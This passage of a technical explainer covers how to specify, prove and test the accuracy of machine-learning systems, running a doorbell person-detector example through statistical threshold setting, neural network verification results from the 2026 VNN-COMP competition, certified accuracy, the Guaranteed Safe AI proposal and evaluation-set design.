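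Hoag and colleagues demonstrate their software on simulated house prices in two postal areas, requiring predictions to be about equally accurate in both. The software needed about 1,000 data points before it returned any model, and its models were less accurate than ordinary linear regression. However, its models never broke the requirement on new data, while linear regression always did. Hoag and colleagues built this dataset to show the trade-off, so it does not indicate how much accuracy a real project would lose. In earlier work, they often found little loss.

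### Filling in the threshold from labelled data

In program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs, a sketch is a program with blanks that an algorithm fills in so that the program meets a specification. Bastani's statistical sketching applies this idea to statistical specifications. For the person detector, the programmer writes "report a person if the score is at least __" and specifies the desired guarantee and values for ε and δ. The algorithm uses labelled examples to choose the number.

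Suppose the maker has 1,000 independent images that contain people, none of them used in training, and wants a conditional guarantee with ε and δ both at 5%. If the maker picks the threshold that misses exactly 50 of the images, or 5%, the true miss rate will be above 5% about half the time. The maker therefore needs a margin for sampling error, which can be calculated from the binomial distribution, which describes the number of failures in repeated independent trials. If the true miss rate were exactly 5%, the chance of 38 or fewer misses among 1,000 images would be about 4.4%. The chance of 39 or fewer would be about 6%, which is above δ, so the maker may allow at most 38 misses.

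The algorithm can then sort the 1,000 scores and put the threshold at the 39th lowest. The 38 images that score below it are misses, and a higher threshold would cause more. A lower threshold would also be safe, but would cause more false alarms.

The guarantee is sound even though the maker used the same images to choose the threshold. Such reuse is normally suspect, but here misses can only increase as the threshold rises. Let t be the unknown threshold at which the true miss rate is exactly 5%. The chosen threshold is too high only if it lies above t, which requires that at most 38 of the 1,000 scores fell below t. Each score falls below t with probability 5%, so the chance of this is the 4.4% already calculated. The argument ignores tied scores and covers only a choice along a single scale, so it would not apply if the maker had also compared many networks on the same images.

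An implication requirement can go badly wrong under the same procedure. Among 1,000 random images from the busy road, about 20 contain a person. The algorithm may allow 38 failures, so it can set the threshold above every score and miss all 20 while the guarantee remains true. It would choose this threshold, which produces a detector that never fires, because it selects for fewer false alarms.

Bastani evaluated the method on list-processing programs that use neural networks to read images. The resulting programs failed far less often than the 5% that the specification allowed. Some of that margin is intended. In the example above, the expected miss rate at the chosen threshold is about 3.9%. With 100 images instead of 1,000, the procedure would allow only one miss, and the expected rate would be about 2%. Programs with several learned parts have a further margin because of how the method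 divides the error limit among them. A larger margin also means more false alarms, because missing only 2% of people requires a lower threshold than missing 5%.

The method's two case studies are an image classifier for ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, and a precision-medicine program for patients who take warfarin, a blood-thinning drug. In tasks like these, the choice of guarantee greatly affects how many cases a program may miss. ImageNet's standard version has 1,000 categories with the same number of validation images in each, so a program that never reported "goldfish" would still satisfy the implication for goldfish on 99.9% of the images. Patients differ widely in the dose of warfarin they need, and too much can cause serious bleeding. If 10% of patients needed an unusually low dose, an implication limit of 5% would let a program overlook half of them, while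 a conditional limit of 5% would let it overlook one in twenty.

### Dividing the requirement among a program's parts

A user's requirement usually applies to a whole program, while thresholds belong to its parts. Suppose a program takes 20 images from one evening and counts how many show a person. The count is sure to be right if all 20 answers are right. The union bound, a basic rule of probability, limits the chance that something goes wrong:

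P[at least one call fails] ≤ P[call 1 fails] + … + P[call N fails].

Bastani therefore gives each of N calls an equal share of the error limit, ε/N. With 20 calls and a 5% limit for the program, each call may fail 0.25% of the time. If the calls use different components, each with a threshold set from a sample, δ has to be divided as well.

The rule is useful because it requires no assumption about how the failures are related. If they are independent, the rule is only slightly too cautious when the limits are small. For example, twenty independent calls with a failure rate of 0.25% each have a 4.9% chance of at least one failure, compared with the bound of 5%.

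The bound is far too cautious when failures coincide. If low sun ruins all 20 images on the same evenings, so that the detector fails on all of them or none, a limit of 0.25% per call holds the whole program to 0.25%, when a limit of 5% per call would have been enough. The bound is also too cautious when a failure cannot change the result. A program that only has to report whether anybody came can miss a visitor in one image and find the same visitor in the next. A stricter limit leads to more false alarms and takes more data to verify. Even 1,000 labelled examples with no failures would not establish a limit of 0.25% with 95% confidence.

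The shares need not be equal. If 19 of the calls are easy and 0.05% is enough for each, together they use 0.95% and leave 4.05% for the difficult one.

Another option is to set the thresholds for the whole program at once. Kotte (2026), in *PASC*, considers a pipeline that finds names in a text, links each to an entry in a knowledge base and assigns it a type. Each stage scores how doubtful its output is. If each of the three stages stays within its threshold 90% of the time and they are independent, all three do so only 72.9% of the time. Kotte instead takes the worst of the three scores for each labelled example and sets a single threshold on it, which accounts for any overlap between the stages' failures.

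On news text with a 90% target, all three stages stayed within their thresholds 86.5% of the time when Kotte set the thresholds separately, 93.4% with the union bound and 96.4% with the joint method. These results are weaker evidence than they appear, because the joint method overshot the target by more than the union bound did and reached only 76.6% when the target was 80%. The scores also measured each model's confidence in its own output without using the correct answer, so the percentages are not rates of correct results. The mathematical argument for calibrating the whole pipeline does not depend on this experiment, but it requires scores that reflect correctness.

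*Quasar* (2025), which introduces a programming language for code written by language models, applies a similar idea to whole programs. A call to a model may return a set of possible answers, which the program carries through its later steps. For example, a model asked whether part of a picture shows alcohol can return "yes", "no" or both. The system rescales all the thresholds by a single number, which it chooses on held-out data to meet a target such as a 10% error rate. Nobody has to set an error limit for each call, but some of the program's final answers remain uncertain.

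Sometimes the parts' failures add up exactly to the system's failures. In a cascade of language models, a cheap model answers first, and a query goes to a more expensive one only if the cheap model's confidence is too low. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, point out that at most one stage accepts each query, so two stages can never both accept a wrong answer to it. In their example, a stage accepts 10 out of 100 queries and gets two of them wrong. Its error rate is 20% on the queries it accepts but 2% over all queries, and only the 2% can be added to the other stages' contributions, because it is measured over the same queries as theirs.

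Sun and colleagues compared ways of dividing the limit on three public question sets. An allocation that accounted for each model's cost gave between 10.6% and 46.7% more accuracy per unit of cost than an equal split. They also test every stage on held-out data before deploying the cascade, so that if it fails they can tell which stage caused the failure. Each test runs the whole cascade, so a later stage is judged on the queries that earlier stages pass to it. Testing this way is worth doing in any pipeline, because the queries that reach an expensive model are harder than average.

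The headline comparison used a limit of 45% on accepted errors, which few users would tolerate. If every stage rejects a query, the cascade still returns the most confident of the answers, but an error there does not count towards the limit. Users can therefore receive a higher share of wrong answers than the certified figure. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible samples of development data, with no δ to limit how often an unlucky sample leads to a worse cascade.

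### Accuracy written in logic

English leaves denominators ambiguous, and a formal notation can remove the ambiguity. Kawamoto extends a logic of knowledge and probability so that it can express the usual measures of a classifier. Write "flagged" for the statement that the detector reports a person in the image, "person" for the statement that the image contains one, and P_I for "the probability lies in the interval I". Then:

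- Accuracy: P_I (flagged ↔ person)
- Precision: flagged ⊃ P_I (person)
- Recall: person ⊃ P_I (flagged)

The double arrow means that both statements are true or both are false. The symbol ⊃ means that the right side is checked only on the examples for which the left side is true. For the 10,000 images from the busy road, the recall formula is checked on the 200 images with a person, and the precision formula on the 680 that the detector flagged. With I set to "at least 0.95", the accuracy and recall formulas are true and the precision formula is false.

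Bastani's two guarantees differ in where the probability is applied. The implication guarantee is P_I (person → flagged), with an ordinary if-then inside the probability. The conditional guarantee is the recall formula, which excludes the empty porches before measuring the probability. If the detector never fires, the precision formula has no examples to check, and Kawamoto's definition makes it false, so a detector cannot meet a precision requirement by never flagging anything.

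The same notation can express requirements on slices of the data. For example, "Snowy ⊃ (person ⊃ P_I (flagged))" selects the snowy images that contain a person and checks how many of them the detector flagged. A team could write each line of its specification as such a formula and have a program evaluate them all.

In logics of this kind, a formula is true or false in a "possible world", which in Kawamoto's model is a dataset. The same recall formula can therefore be true for images from July and false for images from January. A computer can check such a formula on a finite dataset by going through the examples once. Kawamoto represents the true distribution as an infinite dataset, which can't be checked this way, so a finite test set has to stand in for it.

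Kawamoto acknowledges that a basic statement such as "person" still has no mathematical definition. The notation defines only how labels assigned by people are combined into a measure.

The formulas also have no term for δ. If a detector finds 19 of the 20 people in a test set, the formula for a recall of at least 0.95 is true of that test set. Yet a detector with a true recall of 0.85 would find at least 19 of 20 about 18% of the time. To support a claim about new images, the maker has to add a statistical argument to the formula, and Kawamoto leaves methods for testing and guaranteeing these properties to later work.

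A formula would not depend on one dataset if it had to hold for all of them. Kawamoto calls this total correctness and notes that it is impossible to test in practice because there are infinitely many possible datasets. Robustness is a weaker property that requires the recall formula to hold for every dataset made by slightly changing each test image. There are still far too many of these datasets to test one at a time, but a proof can sometimes cover them all at once.

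## Proving the parts that can be stated formally

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network has some property on every input in a region, however many inputs the region contains. The user supplies the network, the region and a condition on the output. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, give the usual form of the question, which amounts to:

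for every x: if aᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ bᵢ for each input i, then f(x) meets the condition.

For the doorbell camera, each xᵢ is the brightness of one pixel, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the darkest and brightest values it may take. The condition might be that the network's score for "person" stays above the threshold. The verifier returns a proof that the property holds, a counterexample, or no answer.

### How a verifier bounds a network

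The networks that verifiers handle best consist of layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Take a network with one input x and two such units:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose x may lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and the user wants a proof that y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method computes an interval of possible values for each unit, layer by layer. Here h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This doesn't prove the claim, because 2 is above 1.5. The bound is loose because the method treats the two units as unrelated, although both depend on the same x. One of them is always 0, so they can never both be 1.

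The verifier can then split the region at x = 0. For x between 0 and 1, h₁ lies between 0 and 1 and h₂ is exactly 0, so y is at most 1. For x between −1 and 0, h₁ is exactly 0 and h₂ lies between 0 and 1, so y is again at most 1. The two halves cover the whole region, which completes the proof. Splitting could not prove a limit of 0.8, because y = 1 when x = 1. The verifier could try that input and return it as a counterexample.

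Tighter bounds can make splitting unnecessary. Between −1 and 1, h₁ never rises above the straight line (1 + x)/2, and h₂ never rises above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines gives

y ≤ (1 + x)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1.

The x cancels because linear bounds, unlike intervals, preserve how each unit depends on the input. The leading tools carry such bounds through many layers and split the region only where the result is still too loose.

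Splitting can take a very long time. Each ReLU unit whose sum could be either positive or negative doubles the number of cases, so a network with 300 such units has up to 2^300 cases, or about 10^90. A good verifier rules out nearly all of these in large groups. If it runs out of time before it finishes, it returns no answer, and the property may still be true.

### The 2026 competition

Researchers compare verifiers every year at an international competition. In 2026, 13 tools took part, and the organisers set 3,618 instances in 30 benchmarks, where each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The 2025 competition had 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

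The winner in both years was α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with splitting. In 2026 it solved 3,409 instances, or 94%. In the main track, which had 24 of the benchmarks, it proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. Its results varied a good deal between benchmarks:

| Networks | Property | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database and video-streaming networks | Error limits and monotonicity | 194 | 0 | 0 |
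| Power-grid planning | Limits on violations of grid constraints | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Ten safety rules | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | Same answer for reworded sentences | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | Local robustness | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | Local robustness | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classifiers trained to be verifiable | Local robustness | 27 | 11 | 22 |
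| Traffic-sign classifiers | Local robustness | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The smallest network had about 100 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the largest had 138 million. There were only 18 instances for the largest network, and some of them allowed only one pixel to change. The vision transformers had about 70,000 parameters because the people who proposed them had cut down the architecture to make verification feasible. Large language models use the same kind of architecture with billions of parameters, far more than any network in the competition.

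Verification tools have still improved a great deal. When researchers first verified the collision-avoidance networks, which have 300 ReLU units each, checking a single property could take anywhere from seconds to days, and some attempts never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances within a limit of about two minutes per instance.

One of those three was Vibecheck, which came second overall. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant. Bak is also one of the competition's organisers. Vibecheck solved 92% of all instances. In the main track, it earned 97% of the winner's score and had no incorrect results, while α,β-CROWN had one. Building a competitive verifier used to take a research group years, so this result suggests that a shortage of verification software will no longer be much of an obstacle.

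The verifiers themselves also need to be checked. The competition's organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no such check when a tool reports that a property holds. A false proof goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer instances, far more than the winner's 123. ACT may be better at them, but it gave wrong answers on 10 other instances. False proofs on this benchmark would also be hard to catch, because its proposers had filtered out most instances with known counterexamples. Another tool, SobolBox, reports that a property holds when a search of sample inputs finds no violation, and its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

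Rounding also causes trouble, because most proofs treat a network's numbers as exact, while a computer rounds them. On 50 properties of an adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and Vibecheck reported 17 counterexamples. That makes 51 results for 50 properties, so the tools must have disagreed on at least one, yet neither lost points. The rules allow this when a counterexample breaks the property only within a small numerical tolerance.

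### What a proof implies about accuracy

A proof can establish that a network is accurate only if the specification contains the right answers. Bollig gives the example of a network with three ReLU units and weights such as 0.33 and 1.13. Its purpose is hard to tell from the weights, but it returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, and 9.026 for 4 and 9, so it seems to approximate the larger input. Unlike "person", "the larger of two numbers" has a definition, so we can work out the network's maximum error. Working through the cases by hand shows that, for any two inputs between 0 and 1, the output is too high by at least 0.062 and at most 0.148. A user who can tolerate an error of 0.15 therefore has a guarantee for every input in that range and needs no evaluation set.

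Learned database indexes are a practical case where accuracy can be specified formally. A database keeps its records sorted by a key, such as a customer number, and an index finds the position of a given key. A learned index uses a neural network to predict the position, and the database then searches nearby. The sorted table gives the correct position of every key. The specification pairs intervals of keys with intervals of positions, and requires the predicted position for any key in an input interval to lie in the matching output interval. If a verifier proves that the prediction is never off by more than 100 places, a search of the 201 places centered on the prediction will find the record, whichever key a user asks for.

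The competition winner proved all 194 properties in the benchmark that contains these indexes, but the networks had been simplified. A real learned index is a tree of small networks in which one network's prediction decides which network runs next. Many verifiers could not handle that selection step, so the benchmark's proposers trained one larger network instead. A company that wanted the guarantee would have to deploy the larger network or find a way to verify the original tree.

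Most other properties are partial specifications, which rule out some wrong answers without identifying the right one. Under one of the collision-avoidance rules in *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017), the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. A network that always advised a sharp left turn would satisfy this rule. Every violation is an error, so the error rate is at least the violation rate, but proving that there are no violations puts no upper limit on the error rate.

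Monotonicity is partial in the same way. It requires the output to move in a fixed direction when an input does, as in the earlier loan example. In a new monotonicity benchmark for the collision-avoidance networks, the leading tools found counterexamples to all 50 properties. Such a result is useful even without an accuracy figure, because each counterexample is a specific case an engineer can examine.

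Experts in computer systems find these rules hard to think of. Few people could say which video quality is wrong for a given state of a network connection. Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems*, take the rules from the older algorithms that neural networks are replacing. They collect records of what several of these algorithms did and look for conditions in which none of them chose certain options. Their program groups similar conditions into a box of inputs and lists every output the algorithms chose there. If the older algorithms only ever chose the two lowest of six video qualities when the connection was slow and the buffer nearly empty, the specification allows only those two.

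Such rules can expose real faults. Other researchers had found that a network for controlling internet traffic sometimes kept cutting its sending rate to the minimum on an excellent connection, and Chaudhary and colleagues' specifications revealed further problems. But the older algorithms are not always right, and people replace them with networks because the networks do better on average. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore treat the specifications as guidance instead of strict requirements.

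For images and text, the property that researchers usually verify is local robustness. A network f is locally robust at an input x if

for every x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε implies f(x′) = f(x),

where ‖x − x′‖ is usually the largest change to any single pixel. (In this formula ε is a distance, not an error rate.) Alberti and colleagues explain its popularity by the difficulty of writing anything else down for such inputs. Local robustness needs no definition of a person, only a photograph and a distance.

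The formula does not include the correct answer, so a proof shows that the answers match, not that they are right. For example, a detector that always answers "no person" is locally robust at every image and for every distance. Local robustness is worth having because it rules out certain attacks and some effects of noise, but it cannot replace accuracy.

### Numerical accuracy and classification accuracy

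The network in a proof can also differ from the one in the product. Alberti and colleagues point out that programs often rescale an image before passing it to the network, a step the specification may omit. If the program divides brightness by 0.25, a proof for changes of up to 0.02 in the network's input covers changes of only 0.005 in the photograph. Many products also run the network in lower-precision arithmetic than its builders used in testing.

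Gopinath, Ghanathe and colleagues (2019) work with such products in *Compiling KB-Sized Machine Learning Models to Tiny IoT Devices*. Their compiler, SeeDot, converts a trained classifier to whole-number arithmetic so that it can run on a microcontroller with a few kilobytes of memory, such as one in a farm's soil sensor. They distinguish the converted program's numerical accuracy, which is a bound on the difference between its output and the exact mathematical result over all possible inputs, from its classification accuracy, which is measured on a test set.

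Numerical accuracy suits formal proof because exact arithmetic defines the right answer for every input. But users care about labels, and numerical accuracy can differ from label accuracy. In the paper's worked example, a classifier returns one label if its score is above zero and another otherwise. The exact score is −3.64, while a cautious conversion to 8-bit numbers gives −2.63 and SeeDot's gives −3.06. SeeDot's score is closer to the exact one, but all three produce the same label.

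The best numerical accuracy can come with worse classification accuracy. An 8-bit number has only 256 values, so the compiler has to trade range against precision. Suppose nearly all scores lie between −1 and 1, but one input in a thousand has a score of 60. If the compiler uses steps of 0.5, it can represent 60, and no score is off by more than 0.5. But it rounds every score between 0 and 0.5 down to 0, so all those inputs get the wrong label. If it uses steps of 1/64 instead, the largest value it can store is just under 2. The score of 60 then overflows and wraps around to 0, an error of 60, but the program labels almost everything else correctly. A compiler that minimises the worst-case error would therefore choose the coarse steps, even though the fine ones would do better on a test set.

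Gopinath and colleagues observed the same pattern on real data. Classification was often more accurate when they let a few outliers overflow than when they prevented overflow on every input, and in some cases the safest rules produced classifiers no better than random guessing. SeeDot therefore tries every available scale and keeps the one that classifies the training set best. Gopinath and colleagues also cite earlier findings that lower precision can improve a classifier's accuracy, because exact arithmetic reproduces all the mistakes of an overfitted network.

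A numerical bound can still support a claim about classification. If the converted score is never off by more than e, the label cannot change on any input whose exact score is further than e from zero. Suppose that, for 93% of the examples in an evaluation set, the exact classifier is right and its score is further than e from zero. The converted program is then right on at least 93% of the set. Measuring the 93% still requires labelled examples, because the proof only relates the two programs' scores.

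### Certified accuracy is an average

Papers on verification often report a "certified accuracy", which sounds like a proof that a network is accurate. It is the share of an evaluation set on which the network gives the right answer and a verifier proves that small changes cannot alter it:

certified accuracy = (1/n) × (the number of examples i with h(xᵢ) = yᵢ and a proof of local robustness at xᵢ).

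Each proof covers one test image and its neighbourhood. The percentage is an ordinary measured accuracy with a stricter condition for success, so it has the same sampling error and depends on the same data distribution. It gives no guarantee for a new photograph. The user could run the verifier on that photograph, but would learn only whether the answer is stable, because there is no label to compare it with.

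Certified accuracy also depends on the verifier and its time limit. One of the 2026 benchmarks uses six image classifiers, each evaluated on 10,000 test images. Two were trained to withstand the same changes to the same small colour photographs, but differ in width. The narrower network had an ordinary accuracy of 83.5% and a certified accuracy of 66.0%, and the verifier ran out of time on 6.6% of the images. The wider network had an ordinary accuracy of 85.4% and a certified accuracy of 60.3%, with 14.3% out of time. If every unfinished case turned out to be robust, the certified accuracies would rise to 72.6% and 74.6%, reversing the ranking. The results therefore show that the narrower network is easier to verify, but not which network is more robust.

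Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, found that chance in training also affects how much robustness can be verified, even among networks with nearly the same accuracy. They trained ten networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, changing only the random seed, which fixes the random choices made during training. All ten were about 99.5% accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.06 percentage points. They then tried to verify each network's robustness around the same 100 test images. At one perturbation size, the share of images they could verify averaged 54%, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points.

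A builder might respond by training ten networks and keeping the one with the most proofs. To see whether its lead would hold on other images, Le and Cao split the 100 images in half and compared the networks' results on each half. For the digits, the correlation between the halves was at least 0.97, so a network that did well on one half did well on the other. For photographs of the Martian surface that the networks checked for frost, the correlation fell as low as 0.31. The proofs for the chosen network remain valid, but its lead on one set of images may be partly luck.

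Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers that proposed ways to improve certified robustness. None reported confidence intervals, and the largest improvement was 9.85 points, smaller than the largest spread between seeds on either dataset. The comparison is a little unfair, because Le and Cao trained one small architecture in the ordinary way, and the spread may be narrower for networks trained to be robust. Still, researchers could report results for several seeds with little extra effort, at least where verification is not too slow.

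### Regions that contain new inputs

Proofs about regions around training images, like those around test images, can fail to cover new images. Geng, Le and colleagues (2023) checked this on handwritten digits in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, with brightness running from 0 to 1. In one example, a test image of the digit 1 differs from its nearest training image by 0.53 at some pixel, yet a change of only 0.2 to that training image makes the network read it as an 8. Any region around the training image that a verifier can prove safe must therefore be smaller than 0.2, so it cannot reach the test image. The largest distance in the 2021 verification competition was 0.05, and in every digit class even the two most similar images were further apart than that. They report that regions around the training images would cover 0% of the test images.

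More training images would help very little. Two people's handwriting differs by whole strokes, which changes some pixels from black to white, while the proofs cover only faint changes in shade.

Geng and colleagues propose defining the region by which of the network's ReLU units are active. A unit is active if its sum is positive and inactive otherwise. For each digit, they run the training images through the network and keep the units that are active on at least 99% of the images or inactive on at least 99%. These units and their states form the digit's activation pattern. The region consists of every input that produces the pattern, however different the pixels are. For the digit 1, a verifier proved that the network classifies every such input as a 1. Of the 1,135 test images of a 1, 959 (84%) produced the pattern.

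The 84% figure applies only to the digit 1. Across all ten digits, 78% of test images produced the pattern for their own digit. Stricter patterns match far fewer images. If a unit only has to agree on 90% of the training images, the pattern includes more units, and only 126 of the 1,135 images of a 1 match it.

Geng and colleagues describe their pattern as, to some extent, a machine-checkable definition of the digit 1, but it defines what this network treats as a 1. The pattern comes from the network under test, and units near the output already reflect most of the network's decision. A network that had learned to recognise the wrong thing would also have patterns, and a verifier might well prove them. In the test set, 24 images matched the pattern of a digit other than their label. Some of these labels may be mistaken, but where they are right, a proof about the pattern would guarantee a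 wrong answer. A program could still use the patterns as a warning system by flagging any input that matches none of them. An evaluation set would still be needed to measure how often the network is right about the inputs that do match.

Later work has tried to build regions from changes that are meaningful to people. In the sentence benchmark from the 2026 competition, the proposers generate rewordings of a sentence, such as a question asking whether the user is talking to a robot, that keep its meaning. A language model turns each version into a list of numbers, and the region is the smallest box that contains them all. The classifier has to give the same answer throughout the box. This covers rewordings that nobody wrote down, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 662 of the 1,080 boxes. These failures are hard to interpret because a counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond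 to any real sentence.

Another benchmark uses small movements of a camera in a room. The winner proved 93 of the benchmark's 100 properties, but the movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Regions based on natural changes are better than regions based on changes in shade only if the proofs can cover changes of a realistic size.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this approach from single networks to AI systems that act in the world. Such a system would have three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification. The guarantee can be probabilistic, for example that the chance of an unacceptable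 effect is below one in a million.

One benchmark in the competition resembles this on a small scale. It has a neural network that controls a small drone, a second network that approximates the drone's physics, and a stability requirement that the drone settle from any starting state in a given region. The winner proved 68 of the benchmark's 80 properties and found counterexamples to the rest. The proofs cover every state in their regions, which no number of test flights could do. But they apply to the approximate model of the drone, so they account for wind only if the model includes it.

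Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that this gap defeats the larger ambition. Proofs concern symbols, and physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules to base a proof on. Even with such rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough. For instance, proving that a DNA synthesis machine will never make anything harmful to people would require a model of the human body far beyond present science. Dickson accepts that formal verification works for software, but doubts that it can give strong guarantees about the physical world. Dickson also predicts that advances in AI will not overcome these obstacles in time.

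The cost of a wrong world model is easy to put in numbers. Suppose the proof limits the chance of harm to ε when the world model is adequate, and the chance that the model is inadequate is q. Then

P(harm) ≤ ε + q.

If ε is one in a million and q is one in a hundred, the guarantee is only about one in a hundred, and reducing ε further would barely improve it. No proof supports q, which in most cases would be somebody's estimate.

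However, a world model can use ranges instead of exact values, such as any wind up to ten metres per second and any motor output between 90% and 100% of full power. The proof then holds for the real drone as long as the wind and motors stay within those ranges, and sensors can warn when they do not. Engineers have long designed bridges similarly. Wider ranges make the property harder to prove and may force the system to act more cautiously, but the compromise seems workable for a drone. Dickson's objection is much stronger for the DNA machine, because nobody knows how to write a range that is certain to cover everything a new sequence could do in a human body but still allows the machine to make anything useful.

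The prediction about AI is already out of date, at least for software. Within about a year, language models' success rate at verifying programs in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, rose from 68% to 96%. As described earlier, the frontier models of late 2025 made proofs easy enough to produce that writing the specification became a leading bottleneck. In 2024 a critic could reasonably argue that the proofs for a large system would take too long, but that argument is now much weaker for ordinary code.

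For ordinary code, this largely leaves the specification as the main difficulty. An AI system that writes a sorting routine can now often supply the proof as well, and a person only has to check that the specification describes sorting. For neural networks, the proof is still difficult too. The best verifier failed on more than a third of the small vision transformer instances, and even if an AI assistant writes better verifiers, the number of cases is still exponential. Many properties are also false. In the main track, more than a third of the instances that the winner solved ended in a counterexample, and those networks would need retraining before anyone could prove the property.

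For systems that act in the world, making proofs easy to produce shifts effort to the world model as much as to the specification. Both are claims that people have to compare with reality, which a proof checker cannot do. Automating the proofs would give people more time for this, which is probably the best argument for the proposal in 2026. The proposal would not help the doorbell's maker much, because even a perfect model of the street would not contain a definition of a person. The maker would still have to collect photographs and count the mistakes.

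## Building an evaluation set and choosing its size

The doorbell's maker has to test any accuracy requirement it cannot prove the doorbell meets. The requirements limit misses by day, misses by night, misses of children and false alarms. A test can provide evidence that the doorbell meets those limits only if the test images are a fair sample, correctly labeled and numerous enough.

### Drawing the sample

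The requirement defines the population as one randomly chosen image from each motion trigger, on all doorbells in use over a full year. To sample from it, the maker needs a list of every trigger in that year and a random number generator to pick from the list. Easier sources tend to be biased. Employees' houses may not be representative of customers' houses, and the images that customers send in with complaints contain far more errors than usual. A larger sample doesn't correct for drawing from the wrong population, so the maker needs to check for that separately.

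A simple random sample contains few rare cases. On the busy road, where 2% of images contain a person, 5,000 random images would include about 100 people and perhaps five children. The maker can instead divide the list into groups, such as day and night, and draw a fixed number from each. To calculate an overall figure, the maker then has to weight each group's result by the group's true share. If the detector misses 2% of people by day and 8% by night, and a quarter of visitors come at night, the overall miss rate is 3.5%. Without weighting, a sample with equal numbers of day and night visitors would give 5%.

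Children are harder to find, because the trigger log does not record who was at the door. Searching for them with the detector would leave out every child that it misses. The maker instead has to pay people to look through many images or recruit families with children, whose doorbells may not be typical.

### Keeping related examples apart

Images from one porch share a door, a camera angle and often a visitor, so they should all be on the same side of the split between training and evaluation data, like the recordings of one speaker in MLPerf Tiny. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) recommends splitting at the highest level of grouping, so that no speaker's texts appear on both sides. The exception is a program that will only process data from people already in the dataset. The doorbell needs to work for new customers,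 so its maker should assign all the images from each doorbell to one side.

Related examples are easy to miss in data that someone else collected. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, examined the standard benchmark for sorting scanned documents into 16 types, such as letters and invoices. Its 400,000 pages come from lawsuits against American tobacco companies. For each test page, they picked the ten most similar training pages, then compared visual details and text. They found that 35.2% of the test pages had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training data, such as the same order form filled in for another purchase. The share was 82% for specification sheets. These figures are probably too low, because the method missed about one in six of the duplicates they had identified by hand.

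Shuffling the pages and splitting them again would not help, because the duplicates are spread evenly through the collection. Somebody has to find and remove them. But whether the same form with different entries should count as a duplicate depends on the intended use. A company that receives invoices from the same suppliers every month will mostly see familiar layouts, so a test without familiar layouts would understate the program's accuracy for that company.

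A clean split also doesn't remove clues that appear throughout the collection. Lawyers had stamped identification codes on 92% of the pages, and a classifier given only features of these codes was right 69% of the time. When Larson and Leach removed the codes, the accuracy of one of the best current models fell by 11 percentage points.

### Labelling and measuring disagreement

At least two people should label a good share of the images separately, from the written rules and without seeing the detector's answers. Suppose two people label 1,000 images. Both see a person in 15, each sees a person in 5 that the other calls empty, and both call the remaining 975 empty. They agree on 99% of the images, but two people who each answered "person" at random 2% of the time would agree on about 96%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

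κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.99 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) ≈ 0.74.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. It also helps to check agreement on the rare answer alone. The two labellers gave 40 "person" labels in total, and only 30 of those matched the other labeller's answer. If people disagree about a quarter of the "person" labels, the maker can hardly establish that the detector misses at most 5% of people. The maker first has to improve the labelling rules, and then have a third person settle the remaining disagreements.

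Larson and Leach measured a similar agreement, 0.74, on 1,500 documents from five categories, using a version of kappa for several labellers. That level is conventionally called "substantial". The benchmark's original release didn't define its categories, so they had to write the criteria themselves. Labellers could answer "unsure", and Larson and Leach reported separately the roughly 1% of pages still marked "unsure" after review.

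### Wrong labels

Well-known test sets contain wrong labels, although researchers long treated those labels as correct. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) checked ten of these sets in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. An algorithm flagged examples where a trained model's predictions conflicted with the label, and five crowd workers reviewed each flagged example, or a random sample of them in the two largest datasets. The workers confirmed about half of the flags. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, and about 6% were wrong in the ImageNet validation set. These are minimum figures, because nobody checked the examples that the algorithm had not flagged.

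Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of the models on the two image datasets studied in detail. But on the mislabelled examples alone, larger networks reproduced the wrong labels more often than smaller ones and gave the right answer less often. A company whose data are noisier than these benchmarks could therefore pick the worse model.

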